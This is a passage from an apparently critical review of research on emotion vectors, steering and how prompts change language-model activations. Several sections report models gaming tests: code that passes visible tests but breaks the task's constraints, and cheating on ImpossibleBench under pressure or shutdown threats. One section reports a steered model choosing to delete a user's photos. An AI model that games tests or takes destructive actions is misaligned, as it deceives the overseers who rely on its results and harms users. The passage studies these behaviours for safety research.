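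The subtraction also cancels any emotion that the event itself evokes, because all six replies are about the same event. The sadness vector therefore captures how an instruction to be sad differs from the other instructions, not how bad news differs from good news. It may capture little more than the word "sadness". After subtracting the average for each event, the researchers could separate the six emotions perfectly at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing. A single attention step can copy information about a word in the system prompt to the last token, so at this depth the vectors probably reflect which word the instruction contained.

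Wang and colleagues tested whether the vectors work without the instruction, which the method does not guarantee. For 480 new events, they deleted the instruction and added an emotion vector at the last token in layers 11 to 20. The replies had the intended tone in 91.22 per cent of cases. The judge saw only the text, so the objection that the match is true by definition does not apply to this result.

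However, only the events were new. The six emotions were the same, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the events by the same procedure. The result shows that the vectors generalise to other events, but not that they match a differently worded instruction, an angry user or an alarming situation. The steering was also fairly strong. At each of the ten layers, the researchers added a vector whose length was 8 times the root-mean-square size of the activations. Llama 3.2 3B represents each token with 3,072 numbers, so each addition was about 14 per cent of the length of the residual stream (8/√3,072).

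### Searching for neurons and attention heads

Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. Its contribution to anger is its activity times the dot product of that fixed vector with the anger vector, so the researchers could calculate every neuron's contribution and rank them. The contributions of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component, are harder to calculate, so the researchers set one head at a time to zero and measured how much the projection onto the emotion vector fell.

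They then zeroed the top-ranked components, up to 128 neurons or 8 heads in every layer, while the model responded to the new events with the instruction to express the emotion. They added up the projections over all layers. Zeroing just two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop in this total, and zeroing random ones made almost no difference.

This is a removal test under an emotional prompt, but it measured the projection, not the replies. The researchers chose the neurons that contributed most to the projection, so removing them was almost certain to lower it. Random neurons are a weak control because each contributes very little to any particular direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the components are necessary, but they have shown this only for the activation of the vector, and the model might still have sounded angry without them.

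### Assembling the circuit

To decide how many components to take from each layer, the researchers shifted the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer along the emotion vector, one at a time. They measured how far each shift moved the final activations towards a reference direction, the average of the emotion's vectors from layers 21 to 25. For each emotion, they then chose a set of 560 neurons and attention heads, which they call an emotion circuit, with a minimum number from every layer and more from the influential layers.

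Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues interpret the shared heads as pathways for emotional context in general. These heads might also carry any instruction about style, such as an order to sound formal, but the experiments did not test this.

To control the model's tone, the researchers again deleted the instruction, then added to each circuit component the average change the instruction had caused in it, relative to the other emotions. This produced the intended tone in 99.65 per cent of replies, compared with 98.96 per cent for the instruction and 91.22 per cent for steering.

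The circuit succeeded in about 20 more replies out of 2,880 than the instruction did, though the instruction did slightly better for anger. The circuit's lead over steering is larger, but surprise accounts for about three-fifths of steering's failures. The researchers reported steering at only one strength, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap.

The circuit result is still the most direct evidence here that an instruction and an intervention can share a mechanism. It closely resembles the reverse test described earlier, which adds part of a prompt's effect, at its natural strength, to a neutral run. Part of the instruction's internal effect was enough to reproduce the requested tone. Other components could produce the same tone, so the instruction may not work only through this part.

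Wang and colleagues take spontaneous exclamations such as "Whoa?!" as a sign that the model generates the emotion internally and isn't just following an instruction. But the changes they added were averages from runs in which the model was following an instruction to express an emotion, so the exclamations can't be used to tell the two apart.

### Weaker results in Qwen

The researchers repeated the work on Qwen 2.5 7B, with the circuit at double strength. The table gives the percentage of replies with the intended tone on the new events:

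| Emotion | Instruction | Steering | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |

On average, the circuit succeeded 66 per cent of the time and the instruction 92 per cent. The circuit's success also depended on the event, as it made replies sad in 96 per cent of cases when the outcome was bad but in only 32 per cent when the outcome was good. The instruction to sound sad must therefore do something in Qwen that this circuit does not reproduce.

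Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer towards negative emotions. But the same model readily expresses anger when told to, and Dong and colleagues did steer it towards anger. They also took their vectors from instructed replies, but unlike Wang and colleagues, they added them at every layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the anger vector at double strength raised the average probability that a classifier gave to anger to 95 per cent, from 14 per cent without steering. Wang and colleagues' difficulty therefore seems more likely to come from their steering method than from a general resistance to anger.

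Dong and colleagues took 250 of their 400 test questions from the set they had used to build the vectors, which weakens their test. Only the other 150, neutral questions such as "Is there a form I need to fill out?", were new. Even if all the reused questions had scored 100 per cent, the new ones would have had to average at least about 86 per cent to produce the overall average of 95 per cent. The vectors therefore also work on questions that weren't used to build them, although in this model a general emotion vector at double strength made about 40 per cent of replies go off topic.

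Their results also suggest that the weaker an instruction's effect on a model, the weaker the resulting vector. MiniCPM, a small model that follows instructions less well, produced shorter vectors. Anger reached only 53 per cent at double strength and 94 per cent at four times the original strength.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen's components give more reason to distrust projections. Strengthening the top 256 neurons in each layer raised the projection by similar amounts for anger (248) and disgust (285). But the anger circuit made 18 per cent of replies angry, while the disgust circuit made all replies disgusted.

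The search for heads was also less specific in Qwen. Removing one random head per layer lowered the projection by 129, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. Removing the top-ranked neurons lowered it much more than removing random ones, but the effect was less concentrated in a few neurons than in Llama. Removing the top two per layer produced only 10 to 24 per cent of the drop from removing the top 512.

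### Expressing an emotion and inferring one

A model might use different components to express an emotion and to recognise one in someone else. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) studied recognition in ten models. It used short accounts of real events from people who had reported their own emotion. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is paired with pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife" with fear. The model had to choose the emotion from 13 labels, and the researchers analysed only the accounts it labelled correctly.

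Their main experiment was activation patching between two accounts. Suppose the model is about to answer "pride" for the cobbler. The researchers would replace some of its activations at the last token with those from the knife account, over five neighbouring layers, and check whether the answer became "fear". Replacing the whole residual stream worked well from the middle layers onwards. This is unsurprising in the last layers, because the activations there already contain the answer.

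The more informative patches replaced only the attention outputs. These succeeded in a few middle layers, such as 9 to 11 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, and failed in later ones. Patches to the feed-forward networks worked in slightly later layers. Zeroing the attention outputs instead reduced accuracy most around the same layers and made no difference after them. The simplest interpretation is that attention collects the emotional information from the account, the feed-forward networks process it, and the later layers mostly carry the result forward. However, Maheswaran and Desarkar rarely changed the named emotion by patching attention or feed-forward outputs, so how well such patches work is still disputed.

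Tak and colleagues also found directions for appraisals, the judgements about a situation that many psychologists think give rise to emotions. Adding the direction for "someone else is responsible" at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made "guilt" more common. Making the same changes in the last layers had no effect. So the model seems to use information about who caused an event when it names an emotion, as a human reader would.

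These outputs all label the writer's emotion. A model can correctly answer "anger" in a neutral tone, so the components Tak and colleagues found show how it recognizes emotion in the text it reads, while those Wang and colleagues found change the tone of its reply. In both studies, attention brings emotional information to the last token. In an instruction, that information can come from a single word, but in an account it has to come from the events described.

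The two sets of components could still overlap. Neither study tested both abilities in the same model, and Tak and colleagues did their most detailed work on a smaller version of Llama than Wang and colleagues used. To test for overlap directly, researchers could remove the heads in the anger circuit and have the same model name the emotions in other people's accounts. If its accuracy fell for anger but not for other emotions, the two abilities would share components.

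Two newer studies also remove emotional components, but they too test recognition. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) switches off learned features in Gemma 2 9B and counts how many of the model's correct emotion labels change. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) removes the space spanned by six emotion vectors from a model that also processes images. The model's accuracy at recognising facial expressions fell from 99.3 to 81.4 per cent on one set of photographs, while random removals barely affected it. So recognition relies partly on this space but largely survives without it, much as sentiment classification did when Khan and colleagues removed their emotion space.

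### Removing a direction under an emotional prompt

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) prompted for stories with a particular emotion and removed that emotion's direction at the last layer. This changed the judged emotion by only 2.9 points on average, so a story's emotion is unlikely to depend on a single direction at that layer. The direction could still matter in earlier layers, which a change at the last layer cannot affect.

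Tagliabue and colleagues also removed directions throughout the network, but tested the models on a different kind of prompt. They used 100 conversations in which a user insults the model, rejects its work or accuses it of moral failure, all from categories that strongly activate their pain direction. They altered the parameters of 25 models so that no layer could write along the directions for pain, fear or negative emotion. The replies stayed essentially the same in 24 of the 25 models.

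The unaltered models showed no distress in these conversations. They mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings, so removing the directions could not reduce any distressed behaviour. As Tagliabue and colleagues point out, the result therefore doesn't show that the directions do nothing.

The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes treated hostility as a joke after the researchers removed both versions of the pain direction. When a user wrote "You think nothing. You feel nothing," it answered, "That's a good one!" It did this in 26 of 100 replies, and in none when the researchers instead removed the direction for fear, the direction for negative emotion or a random direction. The pain direction seems to have helped the model recognise hostility, which is closer to detecting an emotion in the text than to adopting it.

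The same study compares the effects of a prompt and a vector on one choice. With the pain vector added, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B chose to delete a user's photos rather than do nothing in 75 per cent of trials. Without steering, the model deleted them in none of its 560 first choices after 140 hostile conversations, even though such conversations activate the pain direction.

The difference may be due to the strength of the steering, as with the "hostile" vector in Claude, because at half strength most choices stayed close to the unsteered model's. Deleting someone's photos is also an extreme act, and the conversations might have affected milder choices that the researchers did not offer.

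None of these experiments evaluates a model's replies when it is told to express an emotion but that emotion's direction has been removed from its middle layers. Wang and colleagues could do this by having GPT-4o-mini judge the replies after the removal as it did before, with no other change to their set-up.

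## Emotional wording from users: visible inside, less so in replies

When a prompt tells a model to sound angry, an angry reply shows only that the model followed the instruction. Most users don't specify how the reply should sound, even when they write angrily or anxiously about something they want done. These emotional messages are a better test of whether a model adopts a user's anger or only processes it as content.

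### Reading the user's emotion just before the reply

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* looked for users' emotions inside seven Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, label 300,000 Reddit comments as neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, joyful, sad or surprised. Many were neutral, so Qwen3-32B rewrote some to add an emotion and wrote about 60,000 new comments. After filtering, about 400,000 texts remained. Original comments make up 58 per cent of the angry texts and 23 per cent of the fearful ones.

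The probe was a small neural network that took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, as input and predicted one of the seven labels. Random guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. At the final layer, the probe was right for 72 per cent of texts in the smallest Qwen3 model and 81 per cent in the largest. When the researchers asked these two models to name the emotion, they were right 51 and 79 per cent of the time, so the smallest model's activations contained much more information about emotion than its answers did.

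"Right" here means agreeing with Qwen3-32B, whose labels can be odd. In one of the paper's examples, the message labeled sad reads, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

The probe's accuracy peaked before the final layer in both models that the researchers tested at several depths:

| Depth in the network (per cent) | Qwen3-4B accuracy (per cent) | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
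| 0 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| 25 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 50 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| 75 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| 100 | 78.8 | 76.7 |

The probe's accuracy starts at chance because the last token is part of the chat format and is the same whatever the user wrote. Everything the probe detected at later layers must therefore have come from earlier tokens through attention.

These accuracies don't show that an angry message moves the activations along an anger vector. The probe had two layers of its own, so it could combine many directions nonlinearly, and it provides no single direction to compare with a vector or steer with. The accuracies are also consistent with the finding that Claude's vectors at this position mostly reflect the coming reply, since a model can store the user's emotion and its own tone along separate directions.

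### Hundreds of tokens later

The researchers also had Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B write replies of up to 512 tokens. They trained a second probe to identify the user's original emotion from a single reply token's activations and position. Its accuracy fell as the reply went on, but the emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest. Joy and surprise faded quickly, and disgust faded much faster than anger.

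This may come from the reply's own words rather than a lingering mood. A model may apologise to an angry user and then spend several paragraphs on how to fix the problem, whereas it can congratulate a happy user in one sentence. The researchers suggest that models keep up a calming or sympathetic tone for longer after negative messages, and a probe could detect the original emotion from such text. To rule this out, researchers could attach the same neutral reply to angry and joyful messages and run the probe on that reply. Even then, the probe could succeed because the model attends to the user's message, as in the search for a lasting emotional state in Claude.

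### Replies that seldom match the user's anger

Qwen3-32B also labelled the emotion of each reply. The table shows the percentage of replies with the same emotion as the user's message, first with no system prompt and then with the system prompt "You are very emotional."

| User's emotion | Qwen3-4B, no system prompt | Qwen3-4B, "very emotional" | Llama 3.2 3B, no system prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, "very emotional" |
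|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Disgust | 14 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Fear | 40 | 48 | 37 | 50 |
| Joy | 81 | 76 | 58 | 56 |
| Sadness | 56 | 95 | 49 | 82 |

Without a system prompt, both models matched users' joy in their replies far more often than users' anger or disgust. Users' anger may still affect some replies, because 62 per cent of Qwen's angry replies followed an angry message.

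When a system prompt told the models to be very emotional, Qwen matched users' anger half as often as before, and Llama only slightly more often. Both models mostly replied with sadness, whatever the user felt, and in each, only about 15 per cent of the sad replies were to sad messages. The researchers call this a sympathetic shift. If a trained professional tone were hiding anger adopted from the user, the prompt might have released it, so the result is evidence against hidden anger. The evidence is weak, because a model may take "very emotional" to mean tearful or tender. The opposite system prompt, "You always remain calm and composed", had less effect overall, but it reduced Qwen's rate of matching anger to 6 per cent.

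### Exam answers that barely change

Training can make a model polite without changing how it works through a problem, so emotional wording may affect the accuracy of its answers even when it doesn't affect their tone. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write one-sentence openings in the user's voice, each expressing one of six emotions, and put them before test questions. Some were rude, and an angry one read, "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" The six sets of questions covered school mathematics, mixed reasoning puzzles, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

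Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 94 to 95 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly without an emotional opening, and no opening changed any of these scores by more than half a percentage point. GPT-OSS lost 1.8 points with angry openings. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question made little difference. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores much more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the rewording, but they report no unemotional paraphrase for comparison, so it is unclear whether the emotion contributed.

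Accuracy varied most on the questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or harmed it. On the medical questions, strengthening "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference. Four graduate students wrote openings for a sample of the medical questions, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with these as with GPT-4o's. This comparison used only 219 questions, so one answer changes the score by almost half a percentage point.

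Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. This worked at least as well as the average fixed opening on all five question sets. They take this as evidence that emotional wording carries a weak but usable signal. However, any six sentences would probably change the answers to some borderline questions, and a network might learn to choose among any six sentences too, so six unemotional openings would have been a useful control.

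Exam questions are also a limited test of adoption, because a model could adopt the user's emotion and still answer correctly. The emotion could affect judgement or effort on other tasks, and one experiment with real users did find a difference. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked people to have GPT-4o draft a toy company's public response to a safety scandal and then request two rounds of improvements. Raters who did not know the user's assigned tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 when users stayed neutral, 3.70 when they praised the model and 3.53 when they expressed anger. When users told the model to be ashamed, the average was 3.32, which was not significantly different from neutral.

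The participants wrote their own messages, so the requests may have differed in more than tone. An angry user may explain in more detail what is wrong with a draft. Bernays and colleagues controlled for message length but not for the changes requested. Even if the anger itself caused the improvement, the result fits a model that treats anger as a sign of dissatisfaction and revises more thoroughly. We would not expect a writer who had become angry to produce a better public statement.

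### Eight follow-up messages

Usman's experiment with impossible coding tasks measured both activations and behaviour, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Bernays and colleagues did not look inside the models. One of the four tasks asks for a function that finds the largest number in any list in a fixed number of steps, without a loop. Qwen 3.5 0.8B attempted each task, received one of eight follow-up messages and, after a short closing prompt, gave its final answer. Five runs of each combination of task and message gave 160 conversations.

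The table summarizes each message and gives three results. The shift is the distance between the average final-layer activations after that message and after the calm one. The other two results are numbers of runs out of 20.

| Message | Gist | Shift from calm | Shortcut wording | Passed all hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | The constraint cannot be met, so answer truthfully | – | 0 | 1 |
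| Curiosity | Why exactly is this impossible? | 34.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | You are doing well, and honesty is right | 24.64 | 0 | 5 |
| Shame | You failed where others succeeded | 24.27 | 0 | 7 |
| Approval | Senior leadership is watching | 39.24 | 0 | 9 |
| Threat | The project ends if this fails, and only visible tests are checked | 27.77 | 2 | 9 |
| Urgency | The system is down, so make it work on the visible inputs | 41.01 | 3 | 8 |
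| Pressure | Only visible tests matter, and a narrow shortcut is acceptable | 24.13 | 11 | 5 |

Pressure shifted the activations least but led to the most shortcut wording. This mismatch may well be real, but neither measurement is good enough to establish it.

When Usman repeated the calm and pressure conditions, the shift between them was 34.24 instead of 24.13, which would rank pressure fourth of the seven messages rather than last. The shifts also stayed below 2.5 until the last of the 24 layers, which mainly prepares the next token. Usman measured them at the end of the reply, and the program cut replies off at 220 tokens, so some may have ended in the middle of the code. A large shift in the last layer could therefore partly reflect where the replies stopped.

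The count of shortcut wording is also a problem, because the program searched for phrases such as "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut". Both appear only in the pressure message, so a model that merely repeated that message would count as taking a shortcut. The count of honest wording has the same flaw, because it relied on "cannot" and "general case", which appear in the calm and curiosity messages, the two that led to the highest counts.

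A stricter sign of a shortcut is code that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. This happened in 3 of 20 runs after the pressure message, 1 of 20 after the approval message and none after the others. The difference between three and none could easily be chance, and no run in the repeat experiment produced such code.

The messages rank differently on the hidden tests. Since no program can solve these tasks within the constraint, code that passes all the hidden tests has almost certainly broken it, perhaps by using a loop. By that measure, the model broke the constraint in 7 to 9 runs with the shame, approval, threat and urgency messages, 5 with the pressure message and 1 with the calm message. Emotional wording may therefore have had an effect that the search for phrases missed. But the calm and curiosity messages also told the model that the task was impossible, which encourages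 it to explain the problem instead of writing working code.

### Adding the pressure vector

Usman steered by adding a pressure vector about an eighth as long as the shift the prompt itself produced in the 0.8B model, and a fifth as long in the 2B model. On the four forced-choice questions, this raised the 2B model's average probability of choosing the shortcut from 51.8 to 58.7 per cent, while steering the other way lowered it to 44.8 per cent. The pressure vector had the reverse effect in the 0.8B model, where the opposite vector raised the probability from 15.8 to 27.2 per cent.

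Usman suggests that the larger model may have more coherent circuits for honesty. A simpler explanation is that the vector was added after the last layer, where no later layers could respond to it, so it did little more than raise the scores of some next tokens and lower others. Because the shortcut was always option B, a vector that happened to favour the letter A would look like a reversal, whatever it represented about pressure. Swapping the two options would test this. This explanation would not account for the reversed effects on Llama's preferences, because Hong steered at an earlier layer.

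### Permission without emotion

The pressure message is more a permission than an emotional appeal. Threat and urgency also point the model to the visible tests, though less directly. All 16 replies with shortcut wording followed one of these three messages. The other five messages, including the clearly emotional shame and approval, produced none in 100 runs. Usman likewise concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than general stress.

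Researchers could separate the effect of urgency from that of permission by writing four follow-up messages, either flat or urgent in tone and with or without the permission, and keeping everything else the same. If flat permission led to as many shortcuts as urgent permission, the urgency would have added nothing. If urgency led to more shortcuts only when the model also had permission, emotional wording might make a model more likely to use an excuse it already has, but not give it one.

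The same four messages would also improve the comparison of activations, since Usman's pressure vector could mostly represent permission. Subtracting the activations for the flat permission message from those for the urgent one would remove what the two share, leaving a shift that researchers could compare with an urgency or desperation vector made from stories.

Such a test needs far more than 20 runs per message, because 20 would leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points on the difference between two rates near 50 per cent. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues object that behavioural claims about language models often rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition.

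Several studies have tested parts of this design. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so models could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loosely worded instruction and 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed tests. Neither instruction was emotional, so changing an instruction's content alone can have a much larger effect than any in Usman's experiment.

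In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play puzzle games with a hidden answer file and a bug they could exploit, and varied the stress in the prompts separately from the strictness of the rules. The most stressful prompts told the model that its existence depended on winning. Stress had little effect on cheating overall, though Claude and Gemini cheated less as it increased. Stricter rules reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it.

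The experiment closest to the missing control rules out the shortcut instead of permitting it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. The prompt included a history of failure, a threat of shutdown, or neither. Across 600 runs, the odds of cheating were 1.76 times as high with either kind of pressure as without it, but the effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

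Ozer and Nti later added an instruction to put the specification first, leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. They tested seven models with this instruction, and none cheated in any of the 280 runs, with or without a history of failure. Five of the seven had cheated in 88 per cent of the matching runs without the instruction.

With a rate of zero, the experiment could not show an effect of pressure, so the result doesn't rule out an influence of emotion where the instructions are ambiguous. In an unplanned analysis of the three models that had cheated in the main experiment, a history of failure and criticism raised cheating from 68 to 86 per cent, while the threat of shutdown made no difference. A history of failure also shows that honest attempts have not worked, so here too the content could explain the increase.

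### One message or many failures

A single emotional message may also create little pressure. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a "task badness" vector from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going badly or well. When they told three models that a fix had failed for the Nth time and changed only N, activation along the vector rose until about the tenth failure. Changing the running time given in the prompt's next sentence had no comparable effect.

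In Qwen3.6-27B, activation along this vector also rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the residual stream's norm over the ten turns before the model cheated on an ImpossibleBench task. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 points. On a task where the model normally cheated 97 per cent of the time, subtracting the vector reduced cheating to 39 per cent, while subtracting a desperation vector reduced it to 64 per cent. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise. In GPT-OSS-20B, activation along the vector did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from honest failures.

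Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the Qwen vector into the part that 53 emotion vectors can account for and the remainder. The emotional part made up 34 per cent of the vector's squared length, but at equal strength it reduced cheating to 33 per cent, while the remainder reduced it to 70 per cent. Emotion-related activations can therefore affect cheating in this model even if emotional wording from a user rarely does. The researchers expect cheating under pressure to be most likely late in long runs of failure, not in response to a single prompt, but they did not test emotional messages from users. Comparing how far Usman's urgency message and ten failed tests each move Qwen3.6-27B along the same vector would show whether a single message creates much pressure.

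## How prompts change activations, compared with adding a constant vector

Ordinary steering adds the same vector, at the same strength, to the activations at every token. A prompt can change the activations a great deal at some tokens of a reply and hardly at all at others, and its effect can depend on the text that follows it. Studies have measured these differences, but mostly with prompts about character traits, answer formats or tasks, so they give only indirect evidence about emotional prompts.

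### A prompt as a change to every token of the reply

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe prompting in the same terms as steering. They have a model write a reply under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They then run the model on the same reply with the instruction deleted, and subtract. At a given layer, the instruction's effect on the *i*th token of the reply is

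*dᵢ* = *hᵢ*(with the instruction) − *hᵢ*(without it)

Both runs use the same reply, so its wording cannot cause the difference. The shifts Usman measured, however, also reflected differences between the replies.

Adding a constant vector *αv* would have exactly this effect if two assumptions held:

- **One direction:** the change at every token lies along the same vector, so *dᵢ* = *cᵢv*.
- **Equal strength:** *cᵢ* has the same value, *α*, at every token.

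Unlike adding a constant vector, prompting changes activations by different amounts at different tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte found that in layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed activations strongly at some tokens of a reply and barely at others. The changes were largest at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the reply could turn sycophantic or not. They saw similar variation with other traits and models.

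The traits they tested were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, not emotions, but an instruction to sound angry probably also affects some tokens more than others. In a reply about a refund, the words "refund form" are much the same in any tone, while an insult could easily come at the start of a sentence. The tone is also still undecided at the colon after "Assistant". The shift measured there could therefore be much larger than the average shift over the reply, and a vector added at that strength to every token would then be too strong for most of them.

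Heyman and Vandeputte also separate the total change up to a given layer from the change that layer itself adds. This matters for steering at several layers, because the residual stream carries every addition forward. A vector measured at layer 10 already includes the prompt's effects in layers 1 to 9, so steering with such vectors at every layer adds the earlier changes repeatedly. Dong and colleagues steered this way, which may partly explain why the replies went off topic when they doubled the steering strength.

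### Letting the strength vary

To imitate prompts more closely, Heyman and Vandeputte keep one direction per layer but let the strength depend on the token:

*hᵢ′* = *hᵢ* + *α* · *λ*(*hᵢ*) · *v*

*λ*(*hᵢ*) = max(0, *w*·*hᵢ* + *b*)

Here *w* is a second vector, used to detect which tokens to steer, and *b* is a constant. If *w*·*hᵢ* + *b* is negative, the token's activation is unchanged. The number *α* still sets the overall strength. In the version that imitates prompting most closely, *v*, *w* and *b* are trained to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The training uses only coherent replies in which the prompt had succeeded.

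The table shows how strongly replies expressed the three traits, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each method, Heyman and Vandeputte chose the strength at which replies were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
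| Trained token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained token-specific strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With a vector at only one layer, varying its strength helped match a prompt's effect on the reply in all three models. Varying the strength made little difference with a vector at every layer, so it is not necessary for matching that effect.

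Most emotion studies use the method in the top row, which scored only about a third to a half as high as the prompt. Its score in Qwen rose to 74.8 when Heyman and Vandeputte allowed less coherent replies, so the vector could produce the traits, but with a greater loss of coherence. When an emotion vector works less well than an instruction, as anger did in Wang and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the reason may be how researchers built and applied the vector, not that the vector and the instruction act on different representations.

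The one-direction assumption also has limits. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as writing without commas or in lower case. In Gemma 2 9B, the prompt succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time and the best token-specific method 71.9 per cent. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, so these instructions probably change the activations along several directions. Some of the gap comes from instructions that specify a number, such as how many sections to write, because a single vector for "use sections" cannot supply the number. "Sound angry" seems closer to a character trait than to a format instruction, but Heyman and Vandeputte did not fit the method to an emotion.

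### How a low cosine can hide a match

Heyman and Vandeputte measure how closely steering imitates a prompt by comparing the two changes at each token. If steering changes the activations by *sᵢ*, the relative error is

|*dᵢ* − *sᵢ*| / |*dᵢ*|

An error of 0 means the vector reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than leaving the activations alone. The error can be large even when the cosine between the two changes is high. If a prompt moves a token's activation by 1 unit and a vector moves it 5 units in the same direction, the cosine is 1 but the error is 4.

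With single-layer steering, errors were above 1 at the layer where the researchers added the vector but fell below 1 in later layers. Even when the added vector was constant, later layers began to show the uneven pattern that prompting produces. A comparison at the steered layer alone would miss this, so activations several layers later are also worth comparing.

For comparison, the researchers measured how much the activations differed between five equivalent instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards, the token-specific method, applied at every layer, matched the activations from sycophancy prompts more closely than those activations matched one another. This is partly expected, because training on all five instructions produces something like their average, which tends to be closer to each instruction than the instructions are to each other. Still, two wordings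 of "be angry" may produce different activations, so it would be unreasonable to expect a vector to match both perfectly.

The result most relevant to cosine tests is in an appendix. The researchers trained constant and token-specific steering at every layer, and both produced activations close to the prompted ones from the early middle layers on. But the two methods' vectors had low cosine similarity at any given layer. The vectors for steering at one layer were also nearly perpendicular to those for steering at every layer.

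A simplified example with two layers and two dimensions shows how this can happen. One method adds (1, 0) at the first layer and (0, 1) at the second, and another adds them in the reverse order. The two methods' vectors have a cosine of 0 at each layer, but if the model carries the first addition forward unchanged, both methods produce a total change of (1, 1). Layers in a real model also transform their inputs, which gives training more ways to reach the same activations. Since training adjusts all the layers together, the vector at one layer partly compensates for the vectors at the others.

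A low cosine between two steering vectors therefore does not prove that they work through different mechanisms. Most emotion vectors are averages and were not trained jointly, so joint training cannot explain every low cosine in the emotion studies. It doesn't explain, for example, the nearly perpendicular vectors for the present and other speaker in Claude. Those vectors also had different effects on Claude's replies, which is better evidence of a real difference. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend finding out what a prompt does at a particular layer by imitating only that layer's contribution while the rest of the model runs with the prompt.

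### What a constant shift leaves out

A single vector could fail for another reason. Even at one token position, a prompt may change the activations differently for each text. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested this by giving a model the same set of texts or images under two prompts. At the last token before the reply, they looked for one rule that would turn the activations under prompt A into those under prompt B. They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one above it:

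| Map | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Shift | Move every text by the same vector |
| Rigid map | Also rotate, reflect or uniformly resize the whole set |
| Rigid map with axis scaling | Also stretch or shrink each axis separately |
| Affine map | Also mix the dimensions in any linear way |
| Nonlinear map | Also bend the space |

The constant vector that best reproduces the change from prompt A to prompt B is the average activation under B minus the average under A, which is how researchers usually make a steering vector. No other constant vector added at that layer could bring the activations closer to those under B, measured by average squared distance over the same texts. The share of the change that this average difference accounts for is therefore the most any constant vector could account for.

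The shift accounted for more of the change than any other step across three language models, three models that also process images, and six datasets. It was most dominant in early layers, where the total change was small. The squared distance between the activations under the two prompts was 0.01 to 1 per cent of their squared size there, compared with 10 to 100 per cent in the top layers. The affine step contributed the next most, mainly in the middle and later layers.

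A shift also moves all the texts together, so no choice of vector can change the distances between them. When a prompt asks about emotion instead of topic, a joyful story about work should end up closer to a joyful story about travel and further from an angry story about work. A rigid map cannot do this either, because it preserves the arrangement of the texts except for its overall size. An affine map can, for example by stretching the dimensions that separate emotions and shrinking those that separate topics. In the experiments, the affine map was the first to come close to the arrangement under prompt B, and the nonlinear map improved on it only slightly.

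To test whether these changes affect the output, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model with prompt A, replaced the last token's activations at one layer with the mapped version, and let the model continue. The shift alone often changed the answer substantially, and more flexible maps brought the answer closer to the one for prompt B.

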